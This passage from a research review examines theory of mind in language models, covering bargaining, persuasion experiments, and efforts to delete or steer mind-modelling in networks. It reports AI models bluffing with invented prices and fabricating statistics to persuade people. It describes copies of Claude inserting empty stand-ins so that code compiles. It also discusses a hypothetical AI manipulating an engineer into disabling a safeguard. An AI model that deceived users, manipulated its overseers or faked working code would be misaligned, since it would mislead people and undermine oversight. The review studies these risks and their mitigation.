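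Much of this improvement didn't require insight into a particular seller. Before training, the buyer mentioned its secret target price in more than half of its messages and rarely opened below it. After training, it opened below its target 78 percent of the time. Keeping the target secret and opening low are good habits with almost any seller. Training on outcomes may also have taught the model to read its opponents, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone. The model learned to bluff too, inventing prices of comparable goods to support its offers.

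Hua and colleagues then tested theory of mind directly in four of the games. At each turn, the model had to write down what the other side wanted, choose its own move, and predict the other side's response. Asking the untrained model to do this lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of good play by GPT-5.2 raised the score to 0.500. When the examples also included GPT-5.2's notes on what the other side wanted and how it would likely respond, the score rose to 0.546, so half of the total improvement over 0.454 came with the notes.

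The notes raised the model's accuracy at predicting the next move by roughly 30 percentage points, from about 54 percent before training. Its accuracy at inferring preferences rose only from 62 percent to between 63 and 71 percent, depending on the game. Among the trained versions of the model, those that predicted the next move better also got better deals, while skill at inferring preferences had little relation to success.

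This is a correlation, and the versions differed much less in how well they inferred preferences, which makes any effect of that skill harder to detect. The choice of games also matters. More than half of the gain from the notes came from haggling over a single price, where everyone knows that the seller wants more money and the buyer mainly needs to know whether the seller will lower the price or walk away. The publisher and the translator would probably benefit more from knowing each other's priorities. The notes also gave the model more text in which to reason before acting, and Hua and colleagues didn't test notes of the same length on another subject.

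If an opponent model only needs to predict responses, it may not have to represent beliefs or desires to be useful. It could learn that sellers who have already lowered their price twice tend to accept the next reasonable offer. According to Povinelli and Vonk, this kind of knowledge could let a chimpanzee trick a rival without understanding the rival's mind. A ban on detailed models of minds would therefore not necessarily make an AI negotiator useless or harmless.

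Researchers sometimes use prompts about the other side's mind to make models act more like people rather than to get a good deal. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such prompts brought models' behavior closer to human norms in 2,700 simulated ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. But most of the differences between ways of reasoning disappeared in an analysis that allowed for similarities among the simulated games.

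In all of these bargaining studies, language models negotiate with each other. Real customers may be less accommodating and harder to read than a model trained to be helpful.

### When the user models the AI

Cooperation between a person and an AI system also depends on how well the person understands the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone, then nine with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 16. People's accuracy improved even on questions that the AI got wrong by itself.

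Riedl and Weidmann measured users' theory of mind by having a language model read what each person wrote to the AI and rate it from 0 to 5. The score rises when users tell the AI what they already know, ask it to check their approach or point out its mistakes. It falls when they write "answer this question" without including the question, or treat the AI like a search engine. Greetings and thanks also raise the score, but the researchers found a stronger link with performance when they used a narrower score that left out such courtesies.

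People with higher scores did better with the AI, but the link between scores and how well people did alone was too uncertain to establish. For a user with a score of 0, working with the AI changes the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by an estimated −0.07, which is practically nothing. But the 95 percent interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so such a user with a 50 percent chance of answering correctly alone could have anywhere from about a 30 to a 67 percent chance with the AI. The data are therefore compatible with a user at zero gaining as much as the average user of Llama-3.1-8B.

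Riedl and Weidmann compared people who already differed in theory of mind, so their estimate doesn't show that removing it would remove the benefit of AI. People who write thoughtful messages to an AI may also be more careful or more motivated. The score also comes from the same messages that the AI answered, so a clear, complete message is likely to get both a high score and a useful answer, whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew.

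Riedl and Weidmann address some of these problems. They controlled for the length and readability of the messages and found that the same person got better answers on questions where that person's score was higher than usual. Stable differences between people can't explain this result. But someone may write a fuller message about a question that is easier to explain or more interesting, and Riedl and Weidmann say their design doesn't establish cause and effect. A more direct test would take real messages, delete whatever shows awareness of the AI's knowledge while keeping the facts of the question, and compare the AI's answers to both versions.

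Even that experiment would test the person's model of the AI, not what happens when the AI can't model the person. Riedl and Weidmann offer only a hint about that. The benefit of working with the AI was largest on the hardest questions and for people who did worst alone, but they found no sign that the effect of difficulty on the benefit differed between users. They suggest that people were adapting to the AI while the AI did little to adapt to them. If so, users gained 16 to 24 points from systems that hardly modeled them as individuals, though the study could have missed a modest amount of adaptation.

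## Persuasion

Language models can shift people's opinions with almost no information about them, even though persuasion seems to depend more than other work on modeling someone's mind. A negotiator can offer a better price, but a persuader has to change what the other person thinks. In one set of experiments, a model persuaded about half of the people it talked to, but it almost always failed with a program that it could persuade only by finding out what information and values the program had.

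### The rules of MindGames

Moore and colleagues designed the game MindGames to test *planning theory of mind*, which means finding out another's mental states and planning actions that will change them. A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, for example the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target's score for a proposal goes up by one for each effect it likes and down by one for each it dislikes.

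Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The table adds some invented effects to an example from the paper. Asterisks mark the effects the target doesn't know about.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at first | Score after two facts | Score after all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | increases* | no effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
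| B | no effect | increases* | increases* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | decreases* | increases | no effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A increases speed and that C decreases safety, the target switches to A. But if the persuader reveals everything, the target switches to B. Every game has this structure, so the persuader loses by revealing either nothing or everything.

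Guessing rarely works either. A persuader who names facts at random *n* times wins with probability

(7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>].

The first part is the chance of mentioning neither of the two facts that would spoil the plan. The second is the chance of mentioning both useful facts, given that the persuader avoids the harmful ones. The product is highest, at about 7.5 percent, when *n* is 6.

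Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with different targets. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In about half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | Persuader | Mental states shown | Mental states hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 65% | 6% |
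| Rational bot | People | 22% | 29% |
| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People playing assigned roles | People | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own opinions | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| People with their own opinions | People | 54% | 37% |

### A target that never volunteers anything

The rational bot in the first experiment is a program that accepts every fact it is given and always picks the proposal with the highest score. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information, and rhetoric has no effect on it. Each condition had about 200 games, so the results are fairly precise. o3 won three times as often as people did when it could see the bot's values and knowledge, but it did no better than chance when it couldn't.

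In one of its hidden games, o3 opened by praising proposal A because it would speed up the development of language models and increase public trust, and it made the same case in its next two messages. It didn't ask whether the bot valued speed and trust until its fourth message. The bot disliked both, so o3 had spent three messages giving it reasons to reject A. The bot also disliked safety, which A would reduce, so it did have a reason to choose A. o3 then claimed that the effect on safety was about three times as large as the others. The game doesn't assign sizes to effects, the bot ignored the claim, and o3 lost.

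In a hidden game about schools, a human player first asked the bot what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked. The bot disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. After an unhelpful remark about student achievement, the player pointed out that option C would increase competitiveness while option A would decrease it, and the bot switched to A.

The averages fit these examples. In hidden games, people asked about the bot's knowledge or values 6.1 times and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 times and revealed 5.3 facts. People were better than o3 at finding out what the bot valued but, unlike o3, they often failed to work out which facts to reveal, even when they could see its values.

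### People as targets

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as the target. Moore and colleagues told them what to value and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. With mental states hidden, o3 won 51 percent of its games, even though it asked about the target's mind less than once every two games. Human persuaders won 34 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. With mental states shown, o3's lead was larger and statistically significant.

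Moore and colleagues then calculated that the bot, given the same facts, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 percent of the hidden games. Judged by their assigned values, people never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19 percent of games they chose better, so they weren't simply gullible. In the example above, moving from C to A helps the target, though B would be better still. The bot also kept its earlier favorite when two proposals tied, while people could switch to the persuader's. o3 may therefore have won some games by doing little more than asking for a proposal that left the target no worse off.

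The chance success rate is also harder to define with human targets, because the 7.5 percent figure depends on the bot's rules. A person who picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time, about as often as human persuaders won.

In the third experiment, the targets kept their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. A persuader could now win by changing what the target cared about as well as what they knew. o3 won 43 percent of the games in which it couldn't see the target's survey answers and 94 percent of those in which it could. Human persuaders won 37 percent and 54 percent. In a game about ocean energy, a participant said that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3 replied that proposal B would raise local biodiversity by more than 20 percent, and the participant chose B. o3 had made up that figure, because the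 game specified only whether each proposal would help or harm marine ecosystems.

The contrast between 94 and 43 percent is weak evidence that knowing people's values helped o3 persuade them. The 94 percent comes from 17 wins in 18 games. Moore and colleagues discarded 224 of the 422 games in this experiment because the target's first choice didn't match the values in the survey, and another 52 because they were unfinished. In the second experiment, they discarded 182 of 413 games for a mismatch and 47 as unfinished. When they included the mismatched games from the third experiment, o3 still beat human persuaders, but seeing the target's values no longer made a significant difference to its success.

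### Whether o3 managed without theory of mind

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can work without planning theory of mind. They think o3 relies on learned associations between what people say and which arguments tend to work, not on a model of how beliefs and desires cause choices. With people, o3 asked little and said a lot, much the same approach that had failed with the bot.

The first part of this conclusion is well supported, because o3 won many games without eliciting the target's views. But it may not have needed to, because targets can reveal their values unprompted. A target who asks which proposal is best for the environment has revealed a value, and the participant who cared about the oceans told o3 so. o3 can use such information, since it won 65 percent of its games against the bot when it had access to the bot's values. The experiments show that a persuader can often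 succeed without first discovering someone's mental states, but they don't show that it can succeed without any theory of mind.

o3's failure against the bot also has several possible explanations. Moore and colleagues mention weak planning over several steps, limits on working memory, and trouble keeping track of who knows what. o3 learned from conversations in which people mostly help each other, and the bot never helped. The bot also relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to recognize facts and questions in the persuaders' messages, and in a check of 74 messages GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained facts. People did better against the same bot, so its behavior alone can't explain o3's failure, but the bot may have been better suited to their shorter, plainer messages.

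Another test suggests that a model can persuade people without following their thinking closely. In *PersuasiveToM*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models read conversations in which one character tries to persuade another, and asked how likely the second character was to agree at each point. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was right 50 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people and 33 percent for guessing. In a large experiment on political opinions, the same version shifted people's views by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Quirks in the questions may partly explain its low test score, though, because several much smaller models scored around 70 percent.

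### Newer models

o3 is now an old model. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested some that came after it, including GPT-5. Instead of talking, the AI moves objects and sends characters in and out of rooms until they have certain beliefs. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it can let him see the clock there, send him out, and then move it. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or as many as three goals at once.

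GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48 percent. GPT-5 was the only one of the six models to beat the human participants. It was about as good at producing beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at answering the questions. In 74 of the tasks, GPT-5 produced the right beliefs but got at least one question about them wrong.

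These results show that a newer model can plan how to change what someone believes, but not that it would win the hidden version of MindGames. In Slater and colleagues' study, the AI controls everything the characters see and they do whatever it tells them, so it never has to find out what they think. o3 was already good at choosing facts once it knew what was in the target's mind, but it had trouble finding that out. GPT-5 would have to play the hidden version against the bot to show whether it still has that weakness.

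### What personal information adds

The largest persuasion studies instead test whether an AI system persuades people better when it has information about them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

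GPT-4 with personal information about participants raised the odds that they would agree more with their opponent's side by 81 percent, compared with human opponents who had no such information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22 percent, which could be due to chance. The same information did not detectably help human opponents.

The study first reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The information raised the odds of someone moving toward GPT-4's side by an estimated 49 percent, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase. If someone's chance of moving was 50 percent without the information, it would be about 60 percent with it, with a range from 49 to 69 percent.

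Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect much more precisely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others were also trained on or guided by personal details such as age and party.

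Personal information added 0.43 points to an average shift of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5 percent. None of the ways of personalizing added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Give the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Use ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Tell the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
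| Have a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models only) | 2.32 |
| Hold a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Use the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues think the main cause is the amount of information in the conversation. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of 0.3 points, and differences in the number of these claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. By contrast, two methods that depend on understanding the listener did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and views.

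When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main conditions, too few to distinguish a large benefit from a very small one. Their corrected result is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding.

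If the benefit was really larger in the debates, one reason may be that Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A debater with room for one argument needs to pick the right one, while a chatbot that talks for nine minutes can try many and see which the listener finds convincing. The version of GPT-4 that had personal information was also told to use it to make more convincing arguments, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

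Whether personalization works may also depend on the kind of information it uses. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched messages to people's psychological profiles. Across studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. Hackenburg had earlier found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic traits. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, reject the conclusion that personalization doesn't work, since they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it. Someone's age and education may be poor guides to which argument will persuade them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points out that large studies find little benefit from targeting when the generic prompt is already strong.

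*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The individual results varied much more than chance would explain. Only one of the seven studies, Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment, used personalization, so the average provides almost no evidence about how much knowing the listener helps.

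The average is also out of date as a comparison with people, because its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinions by 12.9 points, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders.

None of these studies tested a system without theory of mind. Even without prior information about a person, a chatbot reads what the person writes and can answer the objection behind it. Conversation's advantage over a written message, about three points, may come partly from this adaptation and partly from the greater number of facts in a conversation. The 0.43 points reported by Hackenburg and colleagues is the gain from giving information about the person in advance to a model that can already respond to them. Researchers could separate the effect of adaptation from that of the number of facts by having a chatbot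 give each participant the replies it had written for someone else with the same initial opinion.

### What a limit on mind models would prevent

If generic arguments persuade most people about as well as tailored ones, limiting how well an AI system can model minds would remove only part of its ability to influence people. The system could still produce twenty relevant facts in a few minutes. It could also repeat arguments from its training data, many of them by writers who understood their audiences well, and so benefit from that understanding without modeling the audience itself.

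Some of the generic techniques also use a human model in the broad sense. The program that picked the best reply in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. A rule against detailed models of minds might not cover this program, just as it might not cover a negotiator that only predicts the other side's next move. Requiring the system to tell the truth might not make it much less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

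People may also defer to an AI assistant simply because it is one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied everyday decisions that people knew little about beforehand. The results suggest that people are more likely to follow an AI assistant than an expert, even when the assistant's advice isn't personalized.

But these experiments mostly measure the average effect of one short conversation, and some kinds of manipulation require more. A political campaign can benefit from shifting the views of millions of people by a few points, but an AI system trying to get a particular engineer to switch off a safeguard has to succeed with that engineer, perhaps over several weeks. It would have to find out what the engineer knows, keep its story consistent and notice signs of suspicion. Kumar and Garrabrant feared something closer to this when they warned that modeling people is close to manipulating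 them.

A cautious engineer who says little would also be closer to the rational bot than to a talkative survey participant, and o3 persuaded the bot in only 6 percent of hidden games. Moore and colleagues expect planning theory of mind to matter more with people who examine arguments carefully, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, limiting AI systems' models of human minds would do little about mass persuasion but could protect the people who oversee those systems.

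Some evidence suggests that a model of the listener helps when the persuader knows how to use it. *ToMAP* (2025) trained a small language model to persuade another language model and gave the persuader predictions of the listener's attitudes. After training, the persuader's average score on three sets of topics was 19.2 with these predictions and 11.9 without them. Before training, the predictions made no difference. The benefit is much larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found with people, but a language model may be easier to predict and persuade than a person.

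Lasting influence may also depend more on knowing the person. The 12.9-point shift that AI produced in the comparison with expert persuaders had shrunk to 1.9 points when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. To prevent this fading, a persuader has to come back, and each new conversation is a chance to learn what worked on that person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly covers public policy and participants in the United States and Britain. An experiment on long-term manipulation would have the same AI talk to the same people for weeks, with and without access to what it had learned about them.

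## Deleting mind-modeling from a trained network

If limiting how well AI systems model human minds could protect the people who oversee them, developers might try to remove this ability from a trained model. Researchers have disabled small parts of about 30 language models to test the effect on theory of mind. Theory-of-mind scores usually fell, but the models also got worse at other tasks, such as copying text, keeping track of objects or understanding indirect remarks. Nobody has yet removed a model's theory of mind without damaging its other abilities.

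### What a clean deletion would look like

After a clean deletion, a model should do no better on theory-of-mind tests than a system that ignores beliefs. A model that had lost only its theory of mind would probably name the place where the object really is, like the younger children who say that Jill will look in the cupboard. It would get false-belief questions wrong and true-belief questions right, whereas guessing between two possible answers would score about 50 percent on both. If both scores fall, the model can probably no longer follow the story.

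The model should also keep its other abilities, such as writing code, proving theorems and following instructions. Disabling any part of a network can do some harm, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of disabling a similar part chosen for some other reason.

Finally, the ability should not come back after a little further training. Developers often train finished models further for new purposes, and someone who wanted a manipulative system could train one to restore the ability. If training on a few hundred stories about beliefs restored the scores, the deletion would only have hidden the ability.

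### Overwriting a few parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and Llama-3-8B has about eight billion of them. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the few that matter most to theory of mind:

1. They wrote stories in the style of standard false-belief tasks. In one, James puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise, and his wife Linda moves them to a cabinet. In the true-belief versions, James sees her move them, she calls to tell him, or she leaves them in the drawer.
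2. They calculated how strongly each parameter affects the model's error on the last word of a story, such as "drawer".
3. They did the same for ordinary web text and crossed off the parameters that ranked high there too.
4. They overwrote the parameters still on the list with the average of the others in the same part of the network.

The importance of parameter *j* in the second step is

*F<sub>j</sub>* = (1/*n*) Σ (∂ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>/∂θ<sub>*j*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, summing over the *n* stories,

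where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's error on story *i* and θ<sub>*j*</sub> is the parameter's value. In a fully trained model, changing the parameter by δ raises the average error by roughly ½*F<sub>j</sub>*δ<sup>2</sup>. A parameter with four times the importance therefore does the same harm when it changes by half as much.

Wu and colleagues then tested 15 models on two kinds of false-belief story and six kinds of true-belief story. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on each group of stories, before and after the change, for five of the models. "Instruct" models have had extra training in following instructions.

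| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 66.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 38.3 → 38.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 61.8 → 63.4 |

Llama-3-8B comes closest to a clean deletion, because it lost 31 points on false-belief stories and less than 7 on the others. Qwen2.5-7B lost about as much on false-belief stories but also lost 21 points on true-belief ones, so it seems to have had more general trouble with the stories. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse only at true-belief stories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 19 points on false-belief stories and lost almost 7 on true-belief ones, though its overall score barely changed.

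These results probably exaggerate the typical effect. Wu and colleagues tried 25 settings for each model, with caps on the share of parameters overwritten ranging from 0.0002 to 0.005 percent, and reported the setting that lowered the overall score most. For Llama-3-8B, that setting overwrote at most 0.003 percent of the parameters, or about 240,000. The largest of 25 drops is probably partly luck. The reported setting also may not be the most selective, since a weaker one might have done less damage to other abilities.

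Overwriting the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect, so the method does find parameters that matter. But most parameters matter little for anything, so this is a weak comparison. The method also chose parameters using both true-belief and false-belief stories, so it may have found the parameters needed to finish any short story about moving objects. A better comparison would overwrite the parameters that matter most for another kind of story, such as one that doesn't involve beliefs.

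The damage to other abilities supports this suspicion. When Wu and colleagues asked the altered models to repeat a text word for word, most did considerably worse, especially with longer texts. Most models also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics, while those in high school mathematics and global facts fell less or even rose. This is mildly encouraging for the prospect of building a model that can do mathematics without understanding people.

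Wu and colleagues consider the harm to general language ability marginal. They measure this harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.14 to 7.46. Llama-3.2-3B, a model less than half its size, has a perplexity of 7.82 when intact. By this measure, the deletion removed almost four fifths of Llama-3-8B's advantage over the smaller model.

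Wu and colleagues trace the problem to how the models represent word order. Llama and Qwen use rotary position embedding, which marks a word's position by rotating parts of its internal representation through an angle that depends on that position. The overwritten parameters are concentrated in the parts that respond most strongly to this marking. A model that can't track order can't tell whether Linda moved the keys before or after James left, and it can't copy a paragraph either. Jamba, which has a different design and doesn't use rotary position embedding, did not get worse at any setting.

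A journal published the study in August 2025 under a new title, *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests in a Stevens Institute of Technology announcement that models form internal "beliefs" using "built-in patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words". If so, overwriting those patterns removes much more than social reasoning.

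### Silencing the units that respond to minds

Neuroscientists look for the brain regions involved in theory of mind by scanning people while they read stories about false beliefs and stories about things like outdated photographs, which also misrepresent the world but have no minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 20 language models. It compared *units*, the individual numbers in each layer's output, instead of brain regions.

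The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,400 short stories based on stories used in brain-imaging experiments. In one, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. A matching story is about a printed bus schedule that is out of date. Another set uses the same story twice with different questions. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. One question is whether Ben believes Nora is trying to cheat him, and the other is how much money he ends up with.

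Tsvilodub and colleagues compared each unit's activity just before the answer in the two kinds of story. They selected the units with the largest reliable differences, up to 1 percent of the total, and set their activity to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units whose activity differed least. Then they tested the models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which included irony, metaphor, sarcasm and indirect answers to questions.

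Theory of mind and pragmatics fell together. The researchers report changes in log-odds, which are easier to understand with an example. By their estimates, a model that began with 70 percent on both kinds of test would end up as follows:

| Units silenced | Theory of mind | Pragmatics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Those that respond to mental states | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| The same number of unresponsive units | 65.9% | 65.0% |

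Most of the loss also occurred when the researchers silenced units that do not distinguish between the two kinds of story. Silencing the responsive units instead added less than two points to the loss. This control may be harsh, however, because a unit that is equally active in both kinds of story can still be important for processing both. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), an earlier study of the method, also includes a comparison with randomly chosen units, which would help determine how harsh the control is.

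The averages also combine eight ways of choosing the units. The units that responded to beliefs in bargaining games had by far the largest effect. Silencing them would lower a score of 70 percent on theory of mind to about 56 percent, while silencing their control units would lower it to 68 percent. It also clearly harmed basic language ability. Silencing the units from the stories about Tom's keys and similar situations had a smaller effect, about six points more than the control, without clear harm to language. Most of the other choices had no more effect than their controls. These included the units that responded to irony and deceit, even though irony is part of pragmatics, a result that Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling.

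Averaged across all the choices, tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another showed no clear drop in basic language ability. But the estimate is too imprecise to establish that language was spared, since the true loss could be as large as the loss in theory of mind.

Entity tracking did get worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues told 13 of the models what several boxes contained, then asked what was in one box. With most methods of choosing which units to silence, performance fell more on this test than on theory of mind or pragmatics. Reasoning by analogy was less affected. The boxes test doesn't involve anyone's beliefs or desires, so many of the units that seemed to respond to minds must also do something more general.

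### What the loss would mean for useful work

Losing pragmatics would matter because people rely on it whenever they give instructions in ordinary language. "Can you make the page load faster?" is literally a question about ability, but it is meant as a request. The copies of Claude that put empty stand-ins in Bun to make it compile followed Jarred Sumner's words but not his purpose. A model with weaker pragmatics might make such mistakes more often, and so be worse at coding even if it wrote each line as well as before.

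Deleting mind-modeling might not be disastrous. Pragmatics scores fell by less than seven points on average, and programmers rarely write instructions in metaphors. A model might interpret "can you" correctly as a fixed phrase, without modeling the speaker's intentions. Users could make up for some of the loss by writing more complete specifications, though this would take time and would not help those who don't know what to specify. Work on formally stated theorems would be affected least. But neither group of researchers tested its altered models on realistic coding jobs or vague requests, so the practical effect is unknown.

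The link with entity tracking may be more serious for programming. In Python, a program can copy a list or give the same list a second name. If the original list then changes, the copy keeps the old values, but the second name refers to the changed list. Sahin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B handles this distinction with many of the same components it uses for false beliefs. The outdated copy is like the belief of a character who didn't see an object move, and the second name is like the belief of one who did.

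They tested whether the components do the same job in both cases by recording how the activity of 22 of them changes when a belief, a photograph or a Python list goes out of date. They added each change to the model's activity while it answered questions about beliefs. The change from the photograph task shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief task itself. The change from Python code shifted it by 15.6.

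A developer who disabled these components to remove false-belief reasoning would therefore risk damaging the model's ability to program, the kind of work that seemed to need mind models least. But on questions about code, the change derived from the belief task had only 36 percent of the effect of the change derived from code, so programming probably also relies on something that false-belief questions don't.

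Shared components would also complicate monitoring. Garrabrant hoped overseers could one day recognize when a system is thinking about people and forbid it. An alarm connected to the components that Sahin and colleagues studied would go off both when the model processes a story in which a character holds a false belief and when it processes code that copies a list.

### Finer tools

None of this shows that theory of mind is inseparable from other abilities, because a broad disruption to a network can impair several abilities at once even if they rely on separate components. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that their method is coarse and recommend tracing how individual components contribute to an answer.

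The abilities may be more separate than the deletion experiments suggest. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared the neurons that models use for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The models used overlapping neurons for tasks that rely on the same network in the human brain, and distinct neurons for tasks that rely on different networks. If social and formal reasoning are largely separate, developers might be able to remove one and keep the other.

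This is compatible with Sahin and colleagues' findings, which came from simple stories, if social reasoning has many neurons of its own but also uses a few shared components. Han and colleagues' result is more encouraging for deletion, but after mapping which neurons a task uses, someone would still have to remove the social ones and check what else was lost.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B answers questions about beliefs in stories where two people each fill a container, for instance Bob with beer and Carla with coffee. The model labels the people, containers and drinks by their order in the story and links the labels that belong together. To answer a question about what Bob believes, it uses his label and the container's to find the label of the right drink, and then retrieves the drink's name.

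Prakash and colleagues checked this by transplanting a label from one story into another. The label pointed to the first drink, but the right answer in the second story was coffee, the second drink. After the transplant, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the second story but not the right answer in either story. So at this stage, the model was carrying a label for the drink and not the drink itself.

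Up to this point, the process is ordinary entity tracking, and deleting it would harm much more than theory of mind. But when the story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another label for that fact and uses it to add her actions to what Bob knows. This step looks like a better target for deletion. Without it, a model might still track who filled which container but no longer work out which characters know about it. Prakash and colleagues did not try to remove the step, and it may serve other purposes, such as working out which program can read which file.

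Developers can also try *steering* a model instead of deleting its components, which means adding to or subtracting from its internal activity while it runs. Most of this work aims to strengthen theory of mind, as Chulo and Joshi did with Gemma-3-4B. An experiment by Sahin and colleagues comes closer to removing it, although they ran it to understand the mechanism. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between false-belief and true-belief stories, then subtracted four times that difference as the model answered new false-belief questions.

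The components that retrieve the answer now attended more to the object's real location, as expected in a model that ignores beliefs. Yet the model still answered 94.2 percent of the questions correctly, down from 96.9 percent, and a random change of the same size lowered the score about as much. When the researchers doubled the steering strength, nearly a third of the answers named neither location. The model's preference for the right answer had weakened considerably, but its answers mostly stayed right until the steering was strong enough to disrupt them.

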